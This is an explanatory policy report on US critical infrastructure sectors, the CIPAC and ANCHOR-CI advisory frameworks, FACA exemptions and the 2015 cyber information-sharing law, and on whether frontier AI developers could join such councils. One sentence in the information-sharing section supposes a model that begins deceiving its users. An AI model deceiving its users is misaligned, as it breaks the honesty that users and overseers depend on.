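# Critical infrastructure sector councils and the proposal to make frontier AI a sector

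## What is a critical infrastructure sector, and who does what in it?

The United States government sorts the industries the country depends on, such as electricity, banking and drinking water, into sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. In each sector, companies and officials prepare for emergencies together through standing councils and warning networks. The question for this report is whether that structure should include the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

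Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 in the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law it passed after the September 11 attacks. The term means systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. According to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the policy research arm of Congress, the wording reflects the worries of its time. It starts from things an attacker might destroy and judges each by the consequences of losing it. That suits a power station better than an AI model. Losing a widely used model could be debilitating if enough of the economy came to depend on it, but "incapacity or destruction" does not obviously cover a model that keeps running and does damage.

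Officials have struggled to apply the definition even to physical things. In 2003, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 160 entries in its national database of critical assets. It then asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database had 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations individually. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. But officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency responsible for it, told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the list was of little use.

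A sector is a group of assets and organisations that serve a common function. Companies identify themselves as part of a sector, so nobody has to rule on individual assets such as pumping stations. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22, sets out the current list of sectors and assigns each at least one sector risk management agency (SRMA), a federal agency that leads the government's work with that sector.

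| Sector | What it covers | SRMA |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Production, storage and transport of chemicals | DHS |
| Commercial facilities | Shops, hotels, business and leisure venues | DHS |
| Communications | Wired, wireless and satellite networks | DHS |
| Critical manufacturing | Processed materials and specialised parts for other industries | DHS |
| Dams | Dams, levees and navigation locks | DHS |
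| Defence industrial base | Design, production and upkeep of weapons | Department of Defense |
| Emergency services | Fire, rescue, ambulance and police | DHS |
| Energy | Electricity; oil and natural gas | Department of Energy |
| Financial services | Credit, investment and insurance | Treasury |
| Food and agriculture | Growing, processing and distributing food | Agriculture; Health and Human Services |
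| Government services and facilities | Public buildings and services at every level | DHS; General Services Administration |
| Healthcare and public health | Care, medicines and medical supplies | Health and Human Services |
| Information technology | Hardware makers, software developers, service providers, the internet | DHS |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | Power and research reactors, fuel, waste | DHS |
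| Transportation systems | Air, road, rail, sea, pipelines and transit | DHS; Department of Transportation |
| Water and wastewater | Drinking water and sewage treatment | Environmental Protection Agency |

Some sectors have subsectors. Electricity is one of energy's two subsectors, and election infrastructure is also a subsector. Frontier AI has no sector of its own. The closest is information technology, which already includes software developers and service providers.

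### Four directives, 1998 to 2024

Presidents built most of this system by directive. Bill Clinton began it in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), after a commission had warned about the growing links between computers and physical infrastructure. Clinton wanted agencies and companies to eliminate any significant vulnerability within five years, which proved far too ambitious. His approach, in which companies would cooperate voluntarily and agencies would avoid new regulation where they could, outlasted that deadline. Industries also began to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), member organisations that collect and share threat information. In December 2000, a congressional commission found that the ISACs were "still embryonic" and that the national coordinator had no budget authority.

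George W. Bush's Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7) followed in December 2003, the year DHS began operating. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was the first directive to formalize the sectors and their coordinating councils. It was mainly meant to protect against deliberate attack, and Bush told agencies to identify the assets that most needed protection. The database that included petting zoos dates from this period.

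After Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the levees around New Orleans in 2005, policymakers stopped treating terrorism as the only hazard that mattered. In February 2013, Barack Obama replaced HSPD-7 with Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which dropped the instruction to list assets. Obama asked for resilience against "all hazards", meaning that services should keep running through a storm or a cyberattack, or recover quickly. He also told DHS to study how trouble in one sector spreads to others. Congress then put parts of the model into law, creating CISA in 2018 and setting out the duties of SRMAs in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021.

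Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 replaced Presidential Policy Directive 21 on 30 April 2024. It confirmed the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as national coordinator for all sixteen sectors, a role that CISA's founding law had already implied. CISA also acts as the sector risk management agency for the eight sectors that the Department of Homeland Security leads alone, so Biden ordered a coordinating office within CISA, separate from the staff who handle those sectors. Disputes between agencies would go to a council of senior officials and, if it could not agree, to the National Security Council.

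NSM-22 also put planning on a two-year cycle. Each SRMA must assess the gravest risks to its sector, consult the sector's companies and write a plan to reduce those risks. The plan must include measures of success and a proposal for any extra powers the government would need to "incentivize and compel" companies to deal with the risks. The Secretary of Homeland Security uses these sector plans and a separate study of cross-sector risks to write a national plan for the President.

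The memorandum also has a category for individual organisations, called systemically important entities. These own, run or control critical infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm on a national scale. CISA draws up the list of these entities with the SRMAs and keeps it secret. Organisations on the list get priority for federal help and information, and regulators may take the list into account when they set requirements. Because it includes "malfunction", this definition comes closer to covering a harmful AI system than the 2001 definition does, but the organisation must still control something that counts as critical infrastructure.

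NSM-22 broke most sharply with the 1998 policy on regulation. Biden judged that voluntary approaches had reduced risk, but not enough, and made minimum security requirements "a primary responsibility of the Federal Government". Experience with pipelines had already pushed policy towards regulation. The Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, had held power over pipeline operators for years but preferred to cooperate with them. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week in 2021, the agency issued binding directives, using power Congress had already given it. A presidential memorandum cannot grant such power, so under NSM-22 agencies had to work with the authority they had and draft requests to Congress for any more they needed.

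### Whether NSM-22 is still in force

NSM-22 appears to be still in force on paper, but the government has put it on hold. In March 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which gave the national security adviser 180 days to review critical infrastructure policy, including NSM-22, and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The order favours a larger role for state and local governments. The deadline passed in September 2025, and by February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find no public result.

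The clearest official statement is in the follow-up notes to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of how well SRMAs had assessed AI risks to their sectors. None of the seventeen assessments it examined had measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so GAO asked DHS to improve its guidance. DHS replied that implementation of NSM-22 was paused for the review. It did not expect final guidance before June 2026 and said agencies would then need more time to plan and act. DHS now aims to fix the AI guidance by the end of March 2027.

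Other official documents from 2026 treat the structure as still in place. A Federal Register notice (2026) shows that in May DHS was still organising public meetings by sector on its cyber incident reporting rule. A mid-2026 GAO report still cites NSM-22 as one source of the National Cyber Director's responsibility for aligning security regulations.

Federal policy on critical infrastructure is still changing. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy*, released in June, calls for risk estimates based on realistic assessments and not on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Anyone who argues for an AI sector because of possible catastrophe will have to address that standard. CISA issued a new strategic plan in October that mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The White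 House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in late November, so NSM-22's present standing may not last.

If the presidential directive were repealed, the definition of critical infrastructure, CISA and the duties of sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) would remain, because they are set out in acts of Congress. The list of sixteen sectors and the push for minimum requirements depend on the directive.

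### One warning, four bodies

Suppose a US intelligence agency learns that hackers plan to break into the control systems of several water utilities. NSM-22 specifies a route for the warning, but the pause makes it hard to know how closely agencies now follow it.

The intelligence agency should notify the FBI, CISA and the sector's SRMA, which for water is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It should write the warning at the lowest classification it can, for instance with a "tearline", below which the text omits sources and methods and can be shared with people without a security clearance. The agencies that receive the warning should then promptly alert the utilities the hackers are targeting, and none of these steps requires a council.

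The rest of the sector also needs to know. Intelligence for the companies as a group should go through the EPA, or at least in coordination with it, to the sector coordinating council, through which utilities and their trade associations deal with government. The council's members know the equipment and can tell officials which plants use it and whether the proposed fix would interrupt supply. The EPA also chairs the government coordinating council, where federal, state and local agencies can decide who will contact the smaller utilities and who will send technical help.

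WaterISAC, the water sector's information sharing and analysis centre, passes the details to individual utilities. ISACs run operations centres, hold exercises and turn raw reports into material that a utility's security staff can use. Much of what they send out is routine. On 2 July 2026, for example, WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) relayed an announcement CISA had made two days earlier.

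Utilities should also send information back. A utility that finds the intruders in its network can report them to WaterISAC, the EPA or CISA. CISA, the civilian government's hub for sharing information across sectors, can then alert other sectors whose companies use the same equipment. But the utility decides what to do about the warning, and nothing in this chain requires it to act.

The four parts do not always exist together. The National Council of ISACs had 24 members in July 2025, although there are only 16 sectors. Space companies founded an ISAC in 2019 without having a sector, which suggests that AI developers could do the same. An ISAC can also close because too few companies use it, as the food industry's did in 2008, six years after it started. It did not return under its own name until 2023, as part of the information technology industry's ISAC.

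### Who chooses, who pays and who can refuse

Sector coordinating councils organise and govern themselves. In NSM-22, Biden asked that they be inclusive and bring in owners, operators and trade associations, but left their membership to the industry. Government has more control over the framework under which councils meet officials. Until March 2025 that was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted their joint meetings from the usual open-meeting rules. CyberScoop reported that CISA appoints the members of its July 2026 replacement, ANCHOR-CI. The government coordinating councils consist of public agencies and are chaired by the SRMA.

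The partnership has little money, and companies pay for the security of their own plants and networks. For a 2023 report, GAO collected written responses from all sixteen sectors, and SRMA officials complained of "limited or no dedicated resources" for the job. CISA's budget line for stakeholder engagement, which covers both its eight sectors and its coordination of all sixteen, was $99.7 million in fiscal 2025. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut it to $37.5 million for 2026.

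Most ISACs are private non-profits, but some have relied on federal money. In March 2025 the administration cancelled funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. This eliminated half of the centre's operating budget for the rest of that fiscal year.

Companies take part voluntarily. They join because the government has threat information they cannot get elsewhere and can analyse national risks that no single firm could, and because the councils let them talk to officials outside a regulatory setting. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described why companies hold back. They may have to pay to fix any weakness they reveal, and they can benefit from the security others provide without revealing anything themselves. To make sharing less risky, Congress passed a 2002 law that keeps certain information companies give DHS confidential, and the Cybersecurity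 Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives them legal protection when they share cyber threat information.

Agencies can compel companies in some sectors to act, under powers separate from the councils. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces safety rules on reactor operators. In a declared grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order electricity companies to take specified measures, but must by statute first consult the industry's coordinating bodies as far as is practicable. The councils themselves only advise, so a council of AI developers on the same pattern could recommend that a member withdraw a dangerous model but could not force it to.

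## How can officials and companies meet in private without breaking the law?

The sector councils exist to give advice, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has regulated groups that advise federal agencies since 1972. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the act covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that the President or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. It exempts groups made up wholly of federal employees and committees that the CIA or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. A council of companies that regularly meets with an agency to agree on recommendations would normally be covered.

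The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, sets out the main duties under the Act in its guide, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. An agency must give public notice before it creates a committee and must determine that the committee is in the public interest. The committee needs a charter, a clear purpose and members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view. A federal official attends its meetings, the committee keeps minutes, and the public can watch unless the agency has a permitted reason to close the meeting.

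Congress wanted the public to know how many of these committees existed, who sat on them and what they cost. It thought they could provide useful expertise, but wanted safeguards against "any special interest" steering their advice.

An official can still ask one company for its opinion. Difficulty arises when an agency keeps meeting the same group to get an agreed position. Nobody can say precisely where one becomes the other, and the Act's broad definition has led to litigation.

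### Section 871 and the creation of CIPAC

After the September 11 attacks, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) needed regular talks with the private companies that, by its own figure, owned about 85% of critical infrastructure. Many of them did not want to share information. The DHS notice *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), which created a framework exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), describes two problems with the law. FACA required 15 days' notice before a closed meeting, which ruled out a quick private discussion of a new threat. And although it had exceptions for sensitive material, companies could not be sure that a court would agree they applied.

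Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (6 U.S.C. 451) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set up advisory committees, appoint their members and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The Secretary must publish each committee's purpose and membership in the Federal Register. A committee ends after two years unless the Secretary extends it in writing, which the Secretary can do any number of times, for up to two years each time.

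DHS turned down many requests to use this power, partly, it said, out of respect for open government. Michael Chertoff, then Secretary, first used it in March 2006 to create CIPAC. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) records that later Secretaries kept the exemption. That renewal was due to last until September 2026, but Congress had never written CIPAC itself into law, so a Secretary could end it, as Kristi Noem did in 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, relies on the same power.

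### How CIPAC worked

An organisation joined CIPAC by joining a council that DHS recognised. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), sector coordinating councils could not require organisations to pay dues to join. Each year the SRMA had to confirm that its sector's council had a balanced representation of owners, operators and trade associations.

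That was a narrower kind of balance than FACA requires. A FACA committee on water safety might need consumer advocates or independent scientists to cover the main points of view. Such people could attend CIPAC meetings only as invited experts. They could supply technical facts but could not lead a working group or help decide its recommendations. Registered lobbyists could take part as representatives of member organisations. Barack Obama had ordered agencies in 2010 to stop appointing lobbyists to advisory bodies, but his administration lifted the ban for CIPAC in its 2014 guidance.

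CISA (2024) explained that CIPAC's rules applied to a meeting only when members meant to reach "consensus advice or recommendations" for the government. The rules did not apply to a briefing on a new threat, or to a meeting of companies on their own unless the government had asked them for joint advice.

Before a CIPAC meeting, a CISA official checked that the proposed agenda fitted CIPAC's purpose. A second official attended to make sure that both companies and government were represented and that only people on the agreed list took part, and could end the meeting if it went off topic. In an emergency, an SRMA could consult CISA's supervising official, then set up a temporary working group and choose its members. CISA could also skip the usual public announcement. CIPAC was cheap to run. DHS put the cost at five full-time staff and about $1.1 million a year.

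CISA published council charters, membership lists and short agendas. CISA's *Cross-Sector Councils Leadership Meeting Agenda* (2024) covers a meeting that ran from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. One item was "Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Through Shared Responsibility". The agenda does not name a speaker or give details of the item.

CISA also kept records of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, but the charter did not require it to publish them. Participants needed written permission to tell the public or the press what they had learned.

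### Four protections that are easy to confuse

Section 871 allows the Secretary to waive only FACA. CIPAC could therefore let companies meet officials in private, but any protection for their documents or against lawsuits had to come from other laws.

| Protection | What it does | Where it comes from | Did CIPAC give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from FACA | Lets a group advise an agency without open meetings or balanced membership | Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 | Yes |
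| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Lets or requires an agency to withhold certain records | The Freedom of Information Act's own exemptions; the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002; the 2015 information-sharing law | No |
| Antitrust protection | Lets competitors exchange cyber threat information | The 2015 information-sharing law | No |
| Protection from liability | Blocks certain lawsuits over monitoring networks and sharing threat information | The 2015 information-sharing law | No |

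The first two are the easiest to confuse. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official called it a common misconception that a FACA exemption also shields records from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone can use FOIA to request records that a federal agency holds, and this included CIPAC's records. An agency could withhold a document only if it fell under one of FOIA's nine exemptions, which cover such things as classified material, trade secrets and information that another statute protects.

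The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme depends on that last exemption. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily give DHS information about the security of its systems, with a written statement that it expects protection. If the submission qualifies, agencies cannot release it under FOIA or state open-records laws. If the company also submitted it in good faith, no one can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The same facts are not protected if an agency obtains them independently.

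Companies had to claim this protection themselves. Under CIPAC's charter, participants were to mark protected information and share it through the proper channel. An unmarked slide could be withheld only under FOIA's general exemptions, and the agency's FOIA office decided whether they applied. A copy held by a state official carried a further risk, because some states' open-records laws have no specific exemption for critical infrastructure.

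### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Cyber threat indicators are signs of an attack or of a weakness an attacker could use, such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique. Defensive measures are ways to stop or limit an attack. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), companies are not required to share either kind of information or to act on what they receive.

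A company that chooses to share threat data must first remove unnecessary personal information from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the company in return receives protection from antitrust liability and certain other lawsuits, and an exemption from federal and state disclosure rules. Much of the sharing can happen without a meeting. Through a DHS programme called Automated Indicator Sharing, a company connects a server to the government's system and automatically receives threat indicators, most of which come from government agencies.

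Lawyers often call the law "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA. *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), from the law firm WilmerHale, describes two more protections that matter to a company when a regulator is present. Sharing information under the law does not waive legal privilege, and the law limits how the government can use that information for regulatory enforcement.

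The protection from lawsuits covers monitoring a network but not operating a defensive measure, according to WilmerHale, which cites the relevant section of the code. The Congressional Research Service's shorter summary also includes "implementing protective actions". A company that blocks suspicious traffic and accidentally cuts off a customer would be unwise to rely on the broader reading.

### Is the 2015 law still in force?

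The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force in early December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress acts. Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it unchanged on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until a funding bill on 3 February extended it to 30 September, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) reported. Another stopgap funding bill set the current expiry date, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported that September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

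The law has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is holding up a long renewal. He will accept one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He objects largely to CISA's past work on disinformation. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law.

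On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Democrats won the Senate in the November elections, so Paul will lose the chair in January. That may make a long renewal easier, but it comes too late for the 11 December deadline.

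It is hard to tell how much harm the uncertainty has done. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might share less without the law's protections. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". His members were already used to sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have deterred organisations that had not yet started. That possibility matters more for a new council of AI developers.

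AI developers would also face uncertainty about what the law covers, because it does not specifically mention AI. Daniel thought that its existing terms could cover much of what companies need to share, but he wanted Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The present law easily covers a stolen password used to break into an AI company, but it is much less clear whether it covers evidence that a model has started to deceive its users if no attacker is involved.

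### The case against closed meetings

CIPAC gave companies regular, private access to the officials who set policy for their industry. Most people affected by the companies' decisions did not have that access. CISA said that closed meetings were not necessarily the right place to discuss future regulations, because federal rulemaking is supposed to be transparent, but it allowed officials to use them to seek feedback on a rule before publishing it. A consumer group would not have known what the companies said, and the published agenda would not have helped much.

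A council's membership could make this worse. The former CISA official, who had worked with sector councils for more than a decade, wrote in CyberScoop that some had stagnant membership, that newcomers faced barriers, and that the quality of recommendations varied. If a few established companies dominate a council, its "consensus" may reflect only their interests.

When DHS created CIPAC, it answered the secrecy objection by arguing that public discussion of weaknesses in a power grid or water system would help attackers, and that companies would not describe those weaknesses if they expected them to be made public. The council could only advise, and officials remained responsible for policy. DHS also promised to hold open meetings where security allowed and to publish periodic reports on CIPAC's achievements. CIPAC's later charter banned participants from using meetings to seek government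 contracts and required them to disclose conflicts of interest.

This is a good argument for closing a meeting about an unpatched flaw, but a much weaker one for closing a meeting about what regulations an industry should face. DHS could have published the final recommendations from those meetings, with sensitive details removed, and still let members speak freely. An AI council would need a rule like this, since its members would have a commercial interest in how the government regulates AI.

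### An example: three rivals and an unpatched flaw

Suppose three rival software companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all use the same open-source code. Alder's engineers find a serious flaw in it, and no patch exists yet. They tell CISA, which arranges a call with all three companies that afternoon.

Alder explains the flaw, and CISA describes what it knows about hackers who might use it. So far this is a briefing and does not need an exemption from FACA, because nobody has asked the companies for collective advice.

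Then the CISA official asks the three companies for a joint recommendation on whether the government should tell hospitals to disconnect the affected software. One call might not turn them into an advisory committee, but a series of calls with the same purpose could. Under CIPAC, the agency could have set up a temporary working group and continued in private. Without an exempt framework, the official's safest course would be to ask each company separately for its own view.

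If Cedar did not belong to a recognised council, CIPAC's rules would have allowed it to answer technical questions but not to help form the recommendation. The same would have applied to a frontier AI developer that had not joined the information technology sector's council.

After the call, Alder sends CISA a technical note. The note is now a federal record that a journalist could request under FOIA. Alder should have marked it as protected under either the 2002 programme or the 2015 law before sending it.

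The 2015 law also allows the three rivals to share details of the flaw without breaking antitrust law, because its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities. They could probably defend an agreement to release their patches on the same day, since an early release by one would show hackers how to attack the other two. They could not legally agree on prices for the repaired software or divide up the customers, because the law does not protect price-fixing or market-sharing, even when a government official is present. An agreement among AI developers to delay a new model would also go well beyond sharing threat information.

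If one of Alder's customers sues because Alder passed on technical details of an attack on the customer's network, Alder should be protected as long as it removed the personal information and followed the law's other requirements. But a hospital that lost patient records through the flaw could still sue Alder for selling faulty software.

If the same call took place on 12 December 2026 and Congress had let the 2015 law lapse, the companies could still advise CISA in private through an ANCHOR-CI council, because section 871 has no expiry date. Alder could still ask for its note to be protected under the 2002 programme. But the 2015 law's antitrust and liability protection would not cover anything new the three companies told one another.

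## What happened when the framework was abolished in 2025 and replaced in 2026?

For almost sixteen months, from March 2025 to July 2026, the sector councils had no framework that let them advise officials in private. This gap gives some idea of what CIPAC had been doing, since work that depended on it should have stopped and other work should have carried on. But the administration was also cutting CISA's staff, so companies lost the framework and many of the officials they dealt with at about the same time, which makes the effects of the two losses hard to separate.

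### How DHS ended CIPAC

Kristi Noem closed CIPAC about eighteen months before its charter was due to expire. She closed other advisory bodies with it, and her order also called for an end to DHS's AI Safety and Security Board, according to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. A DHS spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) said the department wanted to "eliminate redundancies" and reduce waste. CIPAC had been cheap to run, so closing it saved little. Officials also suggested that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats, an explanation Smart Cities Dive called vague.

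Most industry groups objected, but Larry Clinton, head of the Internet Security Alliance, told Axios that CIPAC was badly designed and needed replacing. If Noem meant to clear away old structures and build better ones, he said, "more power to her". An industry source expected CISA to have a replacement within the next quarter, but it took more than a year.

The companies' councils continued to exist because they had always organised themselves, but they lost a legal way to give the government joint advice without following FACA's rules on open meetings.

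### What stopped and what carried on

The clearest effect was in oil and gas. Companies stopped sharing their cyber working groups' findings with the government, and an industry representative said they would wait until they were sure they had CIPAC's protections again. They also cancelled their spring meeting with officials because they did not know what they could safely share. Cybersecurity Dive reported this in mid-2025, after interviewing 14 representatives of the healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications industries.

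Telecommunications companies froze a project with the National Security Agency on attacks by foreign states and paused research on using AI to analyse threats. They were still dealing with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had breached their networks. A task force on the security of technology supply chains, which CISA had led jointly with the telecommunications and information technology sectors, also effectively shut down. Frontier AI has no sector of its own, and information technology is the closest to one.

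Other activities continued after CIPAC ended. A regular call between industry groups from different sectors went ahead as planned in the following weeks. CISA and the intelligence agencies kept giving cleared industry officials a classified briefing on the first Wednesday of each month. One water industry representative thought these briefings were better than the older ones, which reached a smaller group twice a year. The American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser said the FBI's information sharing with hospitals was still "very robust".

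FACA would produce roughly this pattern, because it requires an exemption for regular joint advice but not for briefings. If a working group had kept giving such advice, its papers could have come under FACA's public record-keeping rules, so the oil and gas companies had some reason to be careful. They may still have overestimated what they had lost, because CIPAC had never exempted documents from freedom-of-information requests.

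### Lost framework or lost staff?

By mid-2025 the administration had pushed out roughly a third of CISA's 3,300 staff. Many of the agency's regional advisers had left, and restoring CIPAC would not have replaced them. A water industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that utilities trained to call those advisers no longer knew whom to contact.

Some other losses also had little to do with CIPAC. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme in which companies and officials plan against specific threats, seemed to have gone quiet, but its nearly finished project on gas pipeline security had run into bureaucratic trouble in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. Hospitals lost regular meetings with the Department of Health and Human Services, which was restructuring the office responsible for them. Federal travel restrictions kept officials away from industry events.

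The best evidence on staffing comes from the chemical sector, for which CISA is the SRMA. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, counted 214 active CISA staff supporting the sector at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later. The second figure excludes staff on leave who were about to depart. CISA stopped sending former inspectors to advise individual facilities, cut most on-site assessments, and reserved its incident response team for significant incidents with widespread consequences.

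GAO interviewed the chemical sector coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies. They said companies trusted CISA less because they had lost contacts who knew their facilities and with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of punishment. One company said its CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters, social services and a railway company after an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence. The company said it would not have known whom to call without that person.

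GAO did not mention CIPAC, but this does not prove that its loss was harmless. GAO was studying facility security and warned that its interviews could not be generalized to the whole industry. The chemical sector had also lost mandatory inspections and the vetting of workers for terrorist ties when Congress let the law behind its security regulations expire in July 2023. Still, the chemical companies described the same loss of trust that other industries blamed on the end of CIPAC, and they attributed it to the staff cuts.

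The lapse of the 2015 information-sharing law is easier to rule out as a cause of the early damage, because oil and gas companies had stopped sharing their findings months before the law first lapsed at the end of September 2025. The lapse may have made companies more cautious later.

Losing CIPAC therefore probably stopped some joint work, at least in oil and gas and telecommunications, where industry representatives gave it as the direct reason. The loss of staff better explains the missing contacts and reduced services. It is not possible to say how much each contributed to the overall decline. Most of the people Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were anonymous, and many represented industries that wanted CIPAC back. Neither they nor GAO compared the number of meetings or reports before and after CIPAC ended, or identified an attack that did more damage because of the gap.

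A better test began in July 2026, when DHS restored a framework while CISA was still short-staffed. If oil and gas companies start sharing their findings again despite the staff shortage, that will be good evidence that the framework mattered to them.

### What companies organised for themselves

By May 2026 some infrastructure operators, without waiting for DHS, had formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a trade group whose main goal was to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). In September the group announced that it was adding members and involving chief executives more closely (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). In November it advised chief executives to decide which of their assets mattered most and to test their response and recovery plans, and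 it presented recent technology outages as a preview of worse to come (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

Former officials have also set up their own groups. Kelly Rae Murray, a former head of CISA's chemical security office, co-founded the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, a non-profit that brings companies and agencies together. She describes it in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*.

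Companies in private groups like these can meet on their own, agree on a plan and send it to the government without any exemption. But the groups cannot collect foreign intelligence or give their members security clearances. And if an agency came to rely on one for regular joint advice, the agency would face the FACA problem that CIPAC had solved.

### How ANCHOR-CI works

CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that DHS was close to approving a replacement, but turmoil in the department's leadership delayed it. Markwayne Mullin then succeeded Noem as Secretary. A source told CyberScoop that Mullin sympathised with companies that felt DHS had abandoned them.

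On 1 July 2026 the department published a seven-page notice in the Federal Register establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Its councils, like CIPAC's, can only advise, and they send their recommendations to the Secretary through CISA's director. The notice provides for four kinds of council. A former CISA official writing in CyberScoop suggested the examples in the last three rows of the table below.

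| Kind of council | What it is for | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | One of the sixteen sectors, with separate councils for companies and for government | The existing water or energy councils |
| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors | Drones, AI threats or reliance on foreign suppliers |
| Industry | Industries that do not fit within one sector | Makers and users of industrial control systems |
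| Regional | Risks in one part of the country, with rural operators represented | Earthquake preparation in the Pacific Northwest |

The industry councils could matter most to AI developers. Murray argues that cloud providers, data centre operators and "advanced technology firms" support many sectors without clearly belonging to any of them. AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology professionals, reported that ANCHOR-CI's members can include organisations in emerging industries. A company could therefore join without waiting for the government to recognise a new sector.

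It would need CISA's approval, however. Under CIPAC, each industry chose its own representatives. Under ANCHOR-CI, SRMAs can recommend members, but CISA's director decides who joins, can remove them and can appoint others. Murray adds that CISA must approve the councils themselves, their leaders and any outside experts. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) still describes the sector coordinating councils as self-organised and self-governed. A council may well keep its own rules and working habits, but it no longer makes the final decision on its membership.

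Each council must represent a cross-section of its community, including organisations of different sizes and locations. Its meetings are closed to the public, but CISA must post the agendas. The notice omits many of the detailed rules in CIPAC's charter, such as those on ethics and record-keeping. Murray expected CISA to add them later in bylaws or charter guidance. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether ANCHOR-CI will have the same safeguards against companies using private meetings for commercial gain.

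ANCHOR-CI will last for two years unless the Secretary renews it, the same term CIPAC had. WaterISAC's director of infrastructure cyber defence told Smart Cities Dive that the limited term worried her, but successive Secretaries kept renewing CIPAC for nineteen years. The greater risk is that a Secretary closes the framework early, as Noem did with CIPAC. CIPAC's supporters then asked Congress to write parts of it into law, but the Secretary still decides whether ANCHOR-CI continues.

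### Did companies lose legal protection?

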